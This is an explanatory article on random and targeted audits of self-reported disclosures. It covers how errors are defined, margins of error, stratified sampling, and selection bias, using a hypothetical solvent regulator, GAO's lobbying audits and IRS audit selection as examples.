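# Random and targeted audits for estimating error rates in self-reported disclosures, and their use on AI developers' reports

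## What counts as an error in a self-reported disclosure?

A self-reported disclosure is a report that a person or organisation (the filer) files or publishes about itself. Tax returns are the most familiar kind. Lobbyists also report their clients and fees, factories report what they release into the air and water, and AI developers publish accounts of how they trained and tested their models. Governments and the public depend on such reports because the filer usually knows the facts best. Some of the reports are wrong. To estimate how many, an agency can audit a portion of them, comparing what the filer wrote with invoices, logs, measurements or other evidence. It then calculates an error rate, which is the share of reports, or of single statements in them, that are wrong by a stated definition.

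A hypothetical agency regulates an industrial solvent. Every year, 1,000 firms each file one report on how many tonnes of solvent they used, at which sites, and what they did with the waste. Auditing a report takes a visit and several days with the firm's books, and the agency has staff for about 145 audits a year. It has to decide which reports to audit and what it can then conclude about the other 855.

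### Choosing what to audit

In a random audit, the agency selects reports by chance, with a probability it knows in advance. If it draws 145 of the 1,000 reports with equal odds, each has a 14.5% chance of selection. In a targeted audit, the agency selects a report because something about it suggests an error, such as a figure far below those of similar firms or a sudden drop from the year before. Medical registries, which collect patient data from many clinics, use both methods. *Recommendations for Improving the Quality of Rare Disease Registries* describes audits of a random 5 to 20% of participating sites alongside "for cause" audits, which follow some sign of trouble, such as a site being an outlier among its peers.

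The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long used both targeted and random audits. According to *Tax Administration* (2001), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the IRS aimed its everyday "operational" audits at returns it suspected, often after a computer had screened them. It also audited random samples to measure how well taxpayers complied. The two kinds of results are not interchangeable. If half of the solvent agency's targeted reports turn out to be wrong, the agency has learned very little about the other 855, because it chose the targeted ones for looking wrong.

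Before drawing a sample, the agency must decide whether the unit it counts as right or wrong is the filer, the report or the single statement. In the solvent example each firm files once, so counting firms is the same as counting reports, but often a filer submits several reports and the two counts differ. GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), an annual check on federal lobbyists, used a sample of 101 quarterly reports, in which 11 lobbyists had two or more reports. GAO could project what it found in the documents to all quarterly reports, but it could not project the lobbyists' interview answers to all lobbyists, because it had sampled reports rather than people.

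Counting single statements changes the measured error rate more. In *Self-audits as alternatives to travel-audits for improving data quality*, visiting auditors checked 65 patient records from a network of HIV clinics and judged 92% of the 8,919 entries correct. A record held about 137 entries on average, so an 8% error rate means about eleven bad entries per record. An auditor who failed every record with at least one error might have failed nearly all of them.

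The agency also needs a sampling frame, the list of units it can select for audit. GAO's frame was the 71,497 quarterly reports in the Senate's public database for the four quarters under review. GAO drew a sample from these and removed reports with no lobbying activity or with less than $5,000 in income or expenses, because they contained nothing to verify. Its findings therefore apply only to the larger reports that lobbyists filed.

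### Four kinds of error

The simplest error is a wrong figure, such as when a report gives 60 tonnes but the books show 100. GAO estimated that lobbyists could document their income or expenses for 94% of quarterly reports, and that in about 2% of those the reported amount was off by $10,000 or more. Lobbyists are asked to round amounts to the nearest $10,000, so a smaller gap may just be rounding.

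An unsupported statement is one for which the filer can produce no evidence, though it may still be true. Lobbyists could not fully document what they had written in 6% to 20% of quarterly reports, depending on the item. Income was the best documented item and the names of the individual lobbyists the worst. The law does not require lobbyists to keep such documents, so missing documents are not by themselves a violation.

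Audits differ in how they count claims that lack supporting records. CMS (2026), the agency that runs Medicare, includes payments with too little information to judge in its rate of "improper" payments. The auditors in *Measuring the Quality of Observational Study Data*, a study of another set of HIV records, gave "sourceless" values a separate code from those for correct values, minor errors, major errors and missing data. If five of 100 audited reports are wrong and another eight have no supporting documents, the error rate is 5% if none of the eight count as errors, 13% if all of them do, and somewhere in between if only some do.

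The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed US companies, has a sensible rule for items that an auditor cannot examine. Under its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, the auditor considers whether the overall conclusion would still hold if the item were wrong. The auditor can leave the matter there if it would, but should otherwise consider other ways of getting the evidence.

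Auditors can also disagree about whether a value is wrong or unsupported. In the study of 65 patient records, the clinics' own staff and the visiting auditors checked the same entries and found similar shares correct, 93% and 92% respectively. But the staff found that 5.0% of values contradicted the charts and 1.0% had no source there, while the visitors found 3.8% and 3.0%.

An omission is harder to find than either, because checking the items listed in a report doesn't reveal the ones left out. Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should therefore start from a source that would include the missing items and check it against the accounts. To find sales that a company never recorded, for example, they can sample its shipping documents. The solvent agency could start from suppliers' delivery records and look for each delivery in the customer's report.

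How well this works depends on the outside list, and GAO's review of lobbyists shows the range:

- Lobbyists must report their political contributions twice a year, and the Federal Election Commission keeps a public database of contributions. GAO compared 160 of these reports with the database and found contributions missing from 14. Four of the 14 had declared no contributions at all, so nothing on the page could have prompted a question. GAO's estimate for all such reports is 7%. (Fourteen of 160 is nearly 9%, but half the sample came from reports that list contributions, which make up under a third of filings, and the estimate has to allow for that.)
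- Lobbyists must also disclose senior government posts they have held. Here GAO's staff searched firms' websites and the LegiStorm database, and estimated that 22% of quarterly reports may have failed to disclose a post properly. GAO adds that it cannot be certain of having found every post.
- For affiliated organisations, outside bodies that help to pay for and direct the lobbying, GAO knew of no independent source. It had to take the lobbyists' word.

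A measured omission rate therefore covers only omissions that the outside list could reveal. GAO would have missed any contribution absent from both the lobbyist's report and the election database.

The last kind of error is failing to file a report at all. If 1,100 firms use the solvent and 1,000 report, no audit that samples from the filed reports can select the other 100. The audit results wouldn't reveal the missing firms either, because the error rate among the 145 audited reports would be the same whether no firms or 500 had failed to report. The law that requires GAO's lobbying review does not require it to look for people who failed to register and report, and GAO left them out of scope.

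Finding missing reports takes a second list of those who should have filed. GAO's *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025) matched new registrations against quarterly reports and estimated that 97% of newly registered lobbyists had filed for their first quarter. Congressional officials run similar checks all year, and by December 2025 they had referred 12,391 failures to file, covering ten filing years, to the US Attorney's Office in Washington. Both checks miss lobbyists who never registered. Tax authorities have the same problem and estimate non-filing separately. The IRS projected that it accounted for $63 billion, or 9%, of the $696 billion in tax owed for 2022 but not paid on time.

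### One set of audits, several error rates

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, the error rate depends on how it is calculated. Suppose the solvent agency audits five reports and treats its own findings as correct.

| Report | Reported (tonnes) | Audited (tonnes) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| B | 196 | 200 | −4 |
| C | 60 | 100 | −40 |
| D | 230 | 200 | +30 |
| E | 97 | 100 | −3 |
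| Total | 983 | 1,000 | −17 |

By count, four reports in five are wrong. The agency may decide that 4 tonnes in 200 is too small an error to fail report B, and set a tolerance, which is the largest difference from the true figure that doesn't count as an error. With a tolerance of 5%, only C and D fail. The agency can also measure errors by amount, dividing the tonnes in error by the true total. This rate can be gross, which adds up all the differences regardless of direction, or net, which lets overstatements and understatements cancel out.

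| Measure | No tolerance | 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reports wrong | 80% | 40% |
| Gross amount in error | 7.7% | 7.0% |
| Net amount in error | 1.7% | 1.0% |

All six figures are correct. The net figure is enough for someone who only wants to know how much solvent the industry uses, since 983 tonnes is close to 1,000. But anyone relying on individual reports needs more than the net figure, because firm C left out 40% of its use and firm D's overstatement offsets most of that omission in the total.

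Official error rates differ in these ways. SNAP, the US food-benefit programme, publishes a gross rate by amount, which adds overpayments and underpayments together and expresses them as a share of dollars rather than of households. It measures how accurately states set households' benefits, so it is not strictly a rate for self-reports, but it involves the same choices. For fiscal year 2025 the rate was 10.62%, or $10.1 billion, according to the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2026). *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?*, a personal web page, splits Maryland's fiscal year 2024 rate of 13.64% into 8.85% overpaid and 4.79% underpaid, which would net out at about 4%. It also notes that the underpayment rate leaves out people whom a state wrongly denied any benefits.

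Under USDA's *Quality Control (QC) Error Tolerance Threshold for Fiscal Year (FY) 2026* (2025), states leave errors of $58 or less out of their SNAP error rates unless the household was ineligible. From fiscal year 2028, states will have to pay 5% of benefits themselves if their error rate is above 6%, 10% if it is above 8%, and 15% if it is above 10%, according to the Better Government Lab. The lab has modelled the effect of a proposal in Congress to abolish the threshold.

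The Foundation for Government Accountability (2025), an advocacy group that considers the official rates grossly understated, cites a GAO analysis of 2013 data in which errors below the threshold made up 38% of misspent dollars. FRAC (2025), an advocacy group on the other side of the debate, objects that abolishing the threshold would raise reported error rates without any change in accuracy. Both claims can be true. A threshold also doesn't have to hide small errors, since USDA already requires states to report errors of every size and could in principle publish the rate with and without the small ones.

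Auditors can also define errors badly by accident. While preparing its latest review, GAO discovered that in earlier years it had looked for documents behind every name, agency and issue listed on a lobbying report, including those that the lobbyist said had played no part that quarter. When it excluded these items, the share of reports in its 2024 review with documents for every individual lobbyist rose from 73% to 84%, although no lobbyist had changed anything. Arguably, a name that does not belong on the report is itself an error, in which case the correction hid some errors.

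### Mistakes and lies

None of these rates separates an honest mistake from a deliberate one. Firm C adds 40 tonnes to the gross error whether it misread a meter or deliberately underreported to stay below a legal limit. USDA (2025) stated that the previous year's SNAP rate was not a measure of fraud. CMS says the same of its 6.55% rate for traditional Medicare, noting that in some programmes a missed administrative step is enough to make a payment improper.

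The direction of the errors can help distinguish carelessness from cheating. Careless filers should err both ways, while cheats should err in their own favour, so a net error almost as large as the gross error deserves a closer look. It doesn't prove cheating, because a confusing instruction can push many honest filers the same way. To establish intent, an auditor has to investigate the individual case. A firm that lied about one figure may have lied about others, and the PCAOB standard calls for a broader reassessment when an auditor discovers fraud than when the auditor discovers an error.

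### What the audits are for

An agency may audit to estimate the error rate, to catch offenders or to deter misreporting, and one plan is rarely best for all three. If 50 of the 1,000 solvent reports were wrong, 145 random audits would find about seven of them. That is useful for an estimate, but an enforcement team would want to catch more and would rather audit suspicious reports. It would then have no sound estimate for the rest.

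The IRS estimated the cost of this conflict when it planned more than 150,000 random audits of returns for tax year 1994. According to GAO, the IRS expected $559 million in direct costs, plus the loss of about $1.5 billion in revenue that its auditors would otherwise have collected from their regular targets. The random audits would have brought in about $685 million. The IRS cancelled the plan over the cost, amid complaints about the burden on taxpayers.

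The aims can still help each other. The IRS used earlier random audits to build the formulas it uses to choose audit targets. It reported that the share of targeted audits that ended with no change to the tax fell from about 46% before the formulas to about 19% in fiscal year 1994. But building the formulas usually took more random audits than estimating the error rate precisely, so the aims still had different budget needs.

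Deterrence depends on what filers expect to happen to them. GAO's sample of 101 lobbying reports is large enough for a usable estimate, but any one quarterly report has only about a 1 in 700 chance of being selected. The disclosure law allows penalties of up to $200,000 per violation, but prosecutors told GAO of no civil or criminal action against lobbyists under it in 2025. Purely targeted audits do little to deter a firm that knows what the agency considers ordinary and whose false report looks ordinary.

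## How well does a random audit estimate the error rate?

When an agency picks reports by lottery, nothing about a report affects its chance of selection. On average, the proportion of wrong reports in the sample therefore matches the proportion in the whole population. Picking reports by hand doesn't guarantee this, even if the official suspects nobody, because she may unintentionally choose more reports from nearby firms or more tidy files. A lottery also lets the agency calculate how far the sample's error rate is likely to be from the population's.

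If 50 of the 1,000 solvent reports are wrong, a random sample of 145 will contain about seven wrong reports on average, and about 95% of such samples will contain between 3 and 12.

### The margin of error

The agency sees only one sample and has to reason backwards from it. If it finds seven wrong reports among the 145, its best estimate of the error rate, p, is 4.8%. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the truth. With n audits, the binomial formula for it is

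√( p(1 − p) / n )

which here comes to 1.8 percentage points. The formula treats the audits as independent draws from an endless supply of reports. But the agency never audits the same report twice, and after 145 audits it has only 855 reports left to be unsure about. Norris (2018), in *Sample Design for Audit Populations*, a paper on auditing Medicaid claims in California, therefore multiplies the square of the standard error by a finite-population correction, (N − n)/(N − 1), where N is the number of reports in the population. This lowers the agency's standard error to 1.6 points. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or 3.2 points, so the interval is 1.6% to 8.1%. If the agency repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate.

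This shortcut works badly when errors are few. If the agency had found one wrong report in 145, the interval would have started below zero. The agency can avoid this problem by calculating an exact interval, which means testing every possible number of wrong reports in the population against the sample. It rules out a number if the chance of finding seven or more wrong reports in the sample would be less than 2.5%, or if the chance of finding seven or fewer would be. With 21 wrong reports among the 1,000, the chance of finding seven or more is 2.3%, and with 94, the chance of finding seven or fewer is also 2.3%. That leaves 22 to 93 wrong reports, or 2.2% to 9.3%, so the shortcut put both ends of the interval too low.

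### The number audited matters more than the share

The precision of the estimate depends mostly on the number of reports an agency audits, not the percentage. The table shows the 95% margin of error from 145 audits when 5% of reports are wrong.

| Reports in population | Share audited | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 72.5% | ±1.9 |
| 300 | 48% | ±2.6 |
| 1,000 | 14.5% | ±3.3 |
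| 10,000 | 1.45% | ±3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0145% | ±3.5 |

Beyond a few thousand reports, the size of the population hardly affects the precision of a random audit that checks a fixed number of reports. Auditing the same percentage of two populations can therefore give very different precision. Auditing 10% of 1,000 reports (100 audits) gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, while auditing 10% of 100,000 (10,000 audits) gives 0.4.

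An agency can also choose the margin first and work out how many audits it needs. Adapted from dollar totals to error rates, the formula in Norris becomes

n = z²Np(1 − p) / ( e²(N − 1) + z²p(1 − p) )

where e is the margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. To estimate a 5% error rate to within 2 points, the solvent agency would need 314 audits, against 457 for a very large population. Halving the margin in a large population takes four times as many audits.

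The formula requires a guess at p before any records have been audited. A small pilot audit could supply one, but Norris points out that the organisation would then have to pull its records twice. Setting p at 50% is the cautious choice because it gives the largest sample.

### When the audits find nothing

If 100 random audits find no errors, the error rate could still be about 3%. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of finding no errors in 100 audits is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or 4.8%. The 95% upper limit is the error rate at which this chance is 5%, which for 100 audits is 2.95%. When audits find no errors, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of audits. If the 100 audits were drawn from the 1,000 solvent reports, the limit would be slightly lower, at 28 wrong reports (2.8%), because the population is finite.

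Lobbyists must disclose convictions for crimes such as bribery and fraud. GAO checked criminal records for the 247 people named in its latest sample of quarterly lobbying reports and found no convictions that they should have disclosed. But those people came from only 101 reports. If the reports are treated as a simple random sample, this result is compatible with an undisclosed conviction in up to 2.9% of all reports, or about 2,100 of the 71,497. The real number is probably far lower, since few people have such convictions, but the sample alone can't establish that.

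The same arithmetic gives the chance of catching at least one error:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of reports are wrong, 59 audits give a 95% chance that the sample includes one of them. (This assumes that the auditor recognises every error, which real auditors don't.) For a small population the agency should use the hypergeometric form, which allows for the fact that each audit leaves fewer reports to draw from. If D of the N reports are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is

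1 − C(N − D, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a.

| Reports in population | Wrong reports | Audits for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 19 |
| 100 | 5 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 57 |
| Very large | 5% | 59 |

So with 20 filers, the agency has to audit nearly all of them. Finding one error is also weak evidence of how many there are. If an agency audited a random sample of 59 reports from a large population and found one wrong, the exact 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from nearly zero to about 9%.

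### When a few firms dominate the total

Errors measured by amount are harder to estimate than errors measured by count, because one report can outweigh hundreds of others. Suppose that 20 large firms use 3,000 tonnes of solvent each, while 980 small firms share another 40,000 tonnes equally. One large firm and 49 small ones each report only half of their use. The large firm omits 1,500 tonnes and the small ones omit 1,000 tonnes in total, so 2,500 tonnes are missing.

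A random sample of 145 firms has a 14.5% chance of including the large firm that underreported. The agency will typically estimate that about 1,000 tonnes are missing if the sample leaves that firm out, and about 11,300 if it includes it. Over many samples the estimates average 2,500 tonnes, but hardly any are close to that figure, and the standard error is about 3,700 tonnes.

Stratified sampling fixes most of this. The agency divides the population into groups, called strata, and samples each one separately. It could audit all 20 large firms and spend its other 125 audits on a random sample of the small ones. The large firms would contribute no sampling error. With the same number of audits, the standard error would fall to about 360 tonnes, a tenth of what it was.

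The agency has to decide which claims count as large. Norris found that the best boundaries depend on the error rate and that a common rule for setting boundaries doesn't always find the best ones. The search is easier with Medicaid claims because so many are for the same amount. One population of 1.7 million claims had only about 4,000 different amounts, so there were far fewer boundaries to test.

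An auditor can also use the amounts to project a ratio. In an example from Norris, an auditor checks six claims worth $453.30 in total and disallows $171.90. If the population contained 1,000 claims worth $80,000 in total, the auditor could multiply the average disallowed amount, $28.65, by 1,000 and get $28,650, or apply the disallowed share, 37.9%, to the $80,000 and get about $30,300. The ratio tends to give a better estimate when larger claims contain proportionately larger errors. The choice of method may affect how much the healthcare provider has to repay.

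The agency can also sample firms in proportion to the amount they used. It draws a tonne at random from the 100,000 and audits the firm that used it. Each draw then has a 3% chance of selecting the large firm with the wrong report, and 145 draws have a 98.8% chance of selecting it at least once. A small firm's chance of being selected falls to about 6%. The agency has to correct for these unequal chances before projecting its results, or the large firms will count for too much.

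Both methods need a trustworthy measure of size. For the Medicaid claims, the amount claimed will do, because the main worry is that providers claim too much, and a provider can't overclaim by more than the claim. The solvent agency worries about firms that report too little. A firm that used 3,000 tonnes and reported 60 would look small, so the agency should take its sizes from suppliers' delivery records if it can.

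Election auditors use the same idea when they recount a sample of ballots. *Checking election outcome accuracy* (2009) describes a method that weights each batch of votes by the largest error it could plausibly contain. It then sets the number of draws so that, if the announced result is wrong, the sample will probably include at least one miscounted batch. Closer races require more draws because a smaller error could have changed the winner.

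An auditor may not want to fix the sample size in advance. But an auditor who recalculates an ordinary 95% interval after checking each item, and stops when they like the answer, will be wrong more than 5% of the time. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) constructs "confidence sequences", intervals that remain valid however often the auditor recalculates them. The auditor can therefore stop once the estimated share of misstated money is precise enough. The method can also use outside information to guide the sampling, such as an AI system's predictions of which transactions are wrong. If the predictions turn out to be useless, it stops relying on them.

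### The lobbying audits

GAO's annual audit of federal lobbyists is a good test of these ideas because it is small, public and nearly two decades old. The U.S. Code's *Annual audits and reports by Comptroller General* (2024) requires the head of GAO to audit compliance every year through "a random sampling of publicly available lobbying registrations and reports". GAO used 100 of 67,577 quarterly reports and 160 of 35,034 contribution reports in the edition published in 2025, and 101 of 71,497 and 160 of 35,735 in the June 2026 edition.

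For the quarterly reports, GAO drew 25 from each of four quarters, plus four spares per quarter. Its staff then interviewed the lobbyists with a standard set of questions and went through their supporting documents. For the contribution reports, they asked lobbyists to explain any gaps that the election database had revealed. The main estimates from June 2026, with the largest margin of error that GAO gives for each, were:

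| Finding | Estimate | Maximum margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly reports with documented income or expenses | 94% | ±10 |
| Reports listing federal agencies lobbied, with documents for all of them | 81% | ±14 |
| Quarterly reports that may not have properly disclosed past government jobs | 22% | ±9 |
| Contribution reports that left out a contribution | 7% | ±5 |

The margin for federal agencies is wider because only about half of the reports, roughly 50, listed any. The 22% is the most troubling result, and its margin of error runs from 13% to 31%, or about 9,300 to 22,200 reports. In its online summary, GAO dropped the "may" and stated that 22% of quarterly reports listed lobbyists who didn't fully disclose their past federal jobs. Some of these omissions are probably misunderstandings. The previous year, when the estimate was 21%, GAO suggested that some lobbyists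 may not realise that a paid congressional internship counts.

GAO found omissions in 14 contribution reports from a stratified sample. Ten were among the 80 sampled reports that listed contributions, and four were among the 80 that didn't. The two groups contain 10,510 and 25,225 reports, so applying the sample rates of 12.5% and 5% gives about 2,575 reports with omissions, or 7.2% of the total. Each omission found in the second group represents about 315 reports in the projection. GAO had found only one in that group a year earlier, and the three additional omissions more than account for the rise in the overall estimate from 5% to 7%. A simple random sample of 160 reports would have estimated the overall rate about as precisely, but it would have included only about 47 reports with contributions, too few to say much about them separately.

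Samples this small are poor at detecting change. If 21% of reports had a problem one year, the next year's estimate would have to differ by about 11 points before a simple comparison could rule out chance. The share of reports with documented income rose from 83% in 2016 to 99% in 2017. That change passed GAO's test for statistical significance, but GAO still thought sampling error might explain it. After 19 reviews, GAO can say that most lobbyists document most of what they report, but not whether they are slowly getting better or worse at it.

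### Refusals and corrections

The audit provision of the U.S. Code gives GAO no means to force lobbyists to comply. GAO may request documents and written answers, and if someone refuses for 45 days it may notify Congress. For its second review, *2008 Lobbying Disclosure* (2009), two of the sampled firms declined to meet GAO staff despite repeated contacts. GAO warned them it would give Congress their names, and it printed the names in the report. Both firms changed their minds after the audit closed, too late to affect the results.

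In recent years hardly anyone has dropped out. GAO removed two reports from its 2025 edition because the lobbyists were "unable to participate", and it removed one in 2026. It replaced them with spares, which kept the sample the same size, but GAO still doesn't know what the missing lobbyists would have shown. One or two dropouts in 100 can move an estimate by only a percentage point or two, well within the margin of error.

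More refusals would make the estimate much less certain. If 20 of the solvent agency's 145 firms turned its inspectors away and six of the other 125 had filed wrong reports, the measured error rate would be 4.8%. But the true share in the sample could be anything from 4.1%, if all 20 refusers had reported correctly, to 17.9%, if none had. The usual margin of error does not include this uncertainty. An agency should publish the number of refusals, and preferably also the estimate with every refusal counted as an error.

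Contact from the auditor can also change the reports. Lobbyists amended 23 of the 100 quarterly reports in the 2025 edition after GAO contacted them, five of them before the meeting. GAO suggests that its contact may prompt some lobbyists to check their filings more closely. If the sample was typical, filers would have amended roughly 15,000 other reports if GAO had contacted them. To measure the original error rate, an agency has to keep a copy of each report as it stood before the filer heard about the audit.

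The audit also relies on the legal definition of lobbying. In Roll Call's *GAO most lobbyists follow disclosure rules but some leave out details* (2022), Sarah Bryner of OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, called the audit useful for checking compliance with the rules. But it doesn't check whether lobbyists disclose everything the public might think of as lobbying. For example, the disclosure law doesn't cover campaigns that urge voters to press Congress.

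### Rare errors and wasted visits

Random audits are worst at catching errors that are rare and large. If one of 1,000 solvent firms is hiding something dangerous, 145 random audits have an 85.5% chance of missing it. If ten of the 71,497 quarterly reports concealed enormous payments, GAO's random sample of 101 would have about a 98.6% chance of missing all ten. Stratifying by reported amount wouldn't help much, because reports that conceal large payments may show small ones.

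Most of the effort also goes to checking filers who reported accurately. At a 5% error rate, the solvent agency would make roughly 20 visits for every error it found. Tax authorities accept this when they run random audits for research, because accurate reports count as much towards the error rate as wrong ones.

*Checking election outcome accuracy* recommends letting candidates or their representatives add at least one batch they choose to the random sample. The sample size is calculated on the assumption that someone would investigate a very suspicious batch anyway, and a random sample can easily miss such a batch.

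## What do audits triggered by outliers find and miss?

An outlier trigger is a rule that sends a report to audit when it differs enough from what the agency expects. The agency can base that expectation on the filer's past reports or on those of its peers. For example, if firms that make the same product typically use 10 tonnes of solvent per 1,000 units, a firm that reports 4 tonnes per 1,000 units stands out.

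The agency can also compare a report with someone else's data, such as suppliers' delivery records. The IRS matches the income on a tax return against what employers and banks say they paid. A mismatch is strong evidence, but the agency can find one only where someone else keeps records. In random audits of tax returns for 2001, the error rate was 7.5% for wages, which employers also report to the IRS, and 37.3% for self-employed people's gross receipts, which often have no second source (Bennett, *Preliminary Results of the National Research Program's Reporting Compliance Study*).

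A risk score combines many signs into one number. The agency might give a report three points for low solvent use, two for a sudden drop and one for late filing, and audit the reports with the highest totals. A statistical score uses points calculated from past audits, rather than chosen by an official, so that reports found to be wrong score as far above accurate ones as possible.

### Choosing the threshold

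Suppose that the 950 accurate solvent reports average 10 tonnes per 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The other 50 firms leave out some of their solvent and report 6 tonnes on average, with the same spread. If both groups follow a bell curve, the agency can expect these results from auditing every report below a given cutoff:

| Cutoff (tonnes per 1,000 units) | Audits | Wrong reports found | Wrong reports missed | Audits of accurate reports |
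|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 42 | 1 |
| 5 | 21 | 15 | 35 | 6 |
| 6 | 47 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| 7 | 98 | 35 | 15 | 63 |
| 8 | 193 | 42 | 8 | 151 |

Raising the cutoff from 6 to 7 tonnes finds ten more wrong reports for 51 more audits, and raising it again to 8 finds only seven more for another 95. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harm from a missed error compares with the cost of a wasted visit. In practice, the budget often determines the cutoff. With a budget for 145 audits, the agency can set the cutoff at about 7.6 tonnes and find about 39 of the 50 wrong reports. A random sample of the same size would find about seven.

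The agency needs some random audits to fill in the "missed" column, because its targeted audits never cover reports above the cutoff.

### How the IRS selects tax returns

The IRS has run both random and targeted audits for decades. Its first programme of random audits, the Taxpayer Compliance Measurement Program (TCMP), began in 1964 and usually ran every three years, according to *Closing the gap* (2007), an article from Arizona State University's W. P. Carey business school. The last TCMP study of individuals covered about 50,000 returns for 1988. The cancelled 1994 study was one of three failed attempts to repeat it.

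In 2000 the IRS set up a successor, the National Research Program (NRP), meant to burden taxpayers less. Examiners first compared each return with existing IRS records, such as the taxpayer's three previous returns, and could accept it without an audit if everything matched. Fewer taxpayers avoided an audit this way than the IRS had hoped. In the first study, of 46,007 returns for 2001, examiners accepted only 5.5% as accurate at this stage and sent 89% to a face-to-face audit. Bennett reports that an estimated 39.8% of all returns understated what the taxpayer owed and 8.0% overstated it. With a tolerance of $100, the figures were 32.1% and 4.5%.

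The NRP sample is random but stratified. For 2017 returns, the IRS created 88 strata based on features such as income and type of business, and set a sampling rate for each, according to *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) by the Treasury's inspector general for tax (TIGTA). In the stratum with the highest rate, the IRS aimed for 337 audits from about 46,630 returns, or 0.72%. A computer gave every return a random number between 0 and 1, and a return in this stratum entered the sample if its number was 0.0072 or lower. The chance of selection ranged from 1 in 138 in this stratum to 1 in 58,692 in the largest.

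TIGTA investigated because a news report had questioned whether the selection was random. It concluded that the original samples for 2017 and 2019, each of more than 10,900 returns, were random, and a contractor could reproduce them. But the IRS lacked the staff to audit that many and cut each sample to 4,000, which would make the margin of error roughly 65% wider. To choose which returns to keep, it used new "seeds", the numbers that determine a computer's sequence of random numbers, and didn't record them beforehand. An official could in principle have tried different seeds until a particular taxpayer stayed in the sample. TIGTA found no misconduct, but an agency can easily avoid such suspicion by recording the seed before anyone sees the result.

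The IRS has also piloted AI models to help select returns for the NRP. An estimate from such a sample is sound only if the IRS knows each return's chance of selection, so records of how the models work matter here too. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit models* reported that the IRS had not finished documenting the models when GAO reviewed them. GAO says that by August 2025 the IRS had documented which options it considered and how it set risk levels.

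The IRS does far more operational audits, which are targeted, than random ones. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) used data from 71,900 random audits from five years and 791,900 operational audits from 2014 alone. Even so, the IRS audited only about 0.3% of returns for 2021, according to *What are your chances of being audited* (Sahadi, 2026).

The IRS relies heavily on a risk score called the Discriminant Function, or DIF, to choose operational audits. The details are secret, but Black and colleagues describe the historical approach as a form of linear discriminant analysis, which adds up weighted items from the return to separate likely misreporters from everyone else. A second score estimates the chance that a return leaves out income. Before a high-scoring return is audited, an experienced examiner usually reads it and decides whether anything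 in it needs checking.

Who gets audited also depends on what the score predicts. Black and colleagues found that a more flexible model trained to predict whether a return was wrong moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. A model trained to predict the amount of the error moved them towards high-income taxpayers and brought in more revenue. In random audits, misreporting had been both most frequent and largest on average among the highest earners. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people earning nearly $1 million, partly because it can audit low earners cheaply by post.

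### Why the risk score needs random audits

According to the IRS's *National Research Program Overview* (2023), correct returns are as useful as returns with large errors in the random audits behind the DIF formulas, because the formulas have to distinguish the two. Operational audits provide a poor sample of correct returns, because nearly all the returns in them looked suspicious enough to audit.

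Some tax agencies build their scores from targeted audits anyway. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, warns that these agencies typically treat the audited returns as a random sample, though patterns found in them may not hold for ordinary returns. Scores built this way can also keep missing the same kind of evasion. Suppose a new way of hiding income becomes popular among people whose returns get low scores. The agency doesn't audit them, so its data contain no examples of the trick, and the next version of the score still rates their returns as safe.

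The IRS went a long time without new random audits. The formulas it introduced in January 1993 relied on returns for 1988, and it didn't replace them until January 2006. According to GAO, the share of operational audits that ended with no change to the tax rose from 19% in fiscal year 1994 to 24% in fiscal year 1998. One would expect such a rise as the formulas aged, but a change in the types of return the IRS audited could also have caused it.

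Watching the results of targeted audits only partly solves this. Accounting Today reported that TIGTA has recommended that the IRS use audit results to refine its AI selection models and correct any drift. The results will show if a model flags too many accurate returns, but they can't show which inaccurate returns it never flagged.

Both kinds of audit also require enough auditors. The IRS had 17,517 people in auditing and collections in January 2026, almost 10,000 fewer than in fiscal 2024, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following mass layoffs, Treasury watchdog finds*. FedScoop reported that one official told GAO the IRS could shelve an AI model for flagging returns because it might not have the staff to audit the returns it flags.

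### What flagged reports reveal about the rest

If the solvent agency spends its 145 audits on the firms with the lowest figures, about 39 of the audited reports, or 27%, will be wrong. Applying that rate to all 1,000 reports would suggest 270 wrong reports when there are only 50. Among the 855 unaudited reports, just 11 are wrong, or 1.3%.

This is selection bias. The audited reports differ from the rest because of how the agency chose them. The agency can't correct the 27% by subtracting a standard amount, because it would have found the same 27% if another 200 of the unaudited reports had contained errors that left their figures looking normal.

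An analyst can try comparing audited reports with similar unaudited ones, but this fails if examiners chose which reports to audit using information that the data don't record. In an example from Erard, a tax agency flags every return that claims more than $1,000 in charitable gifts. Half of the flagged returns have valid receipts attached, so an examiner sends only the other half to audit, and the auditors find that these overstated gifts by 25% on average. An analyst who has the amounts but not the receipts would wrongly conclude that the unaudited half also overstated gifts by 25%.

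Erard corrects for this by jointly modeling the chance that the IRS audits a return and the size of the error on it. If returns that the IRS audited for no recorded reason had unusually large errors, the model lowers its estimate for similar returns that the IRS didn't audit. He applied this to US estate tax returns filed in 1992. The audited returns had understated the tax by an average of $54,739. Multiplying that by all 59,176 returns gives a total of $3.2 billion, but the model's estimate was $1.5 billion. The correction depends on the assumption that the unexplained parts of both the chance of an audit and the size of the error follow bell curves.

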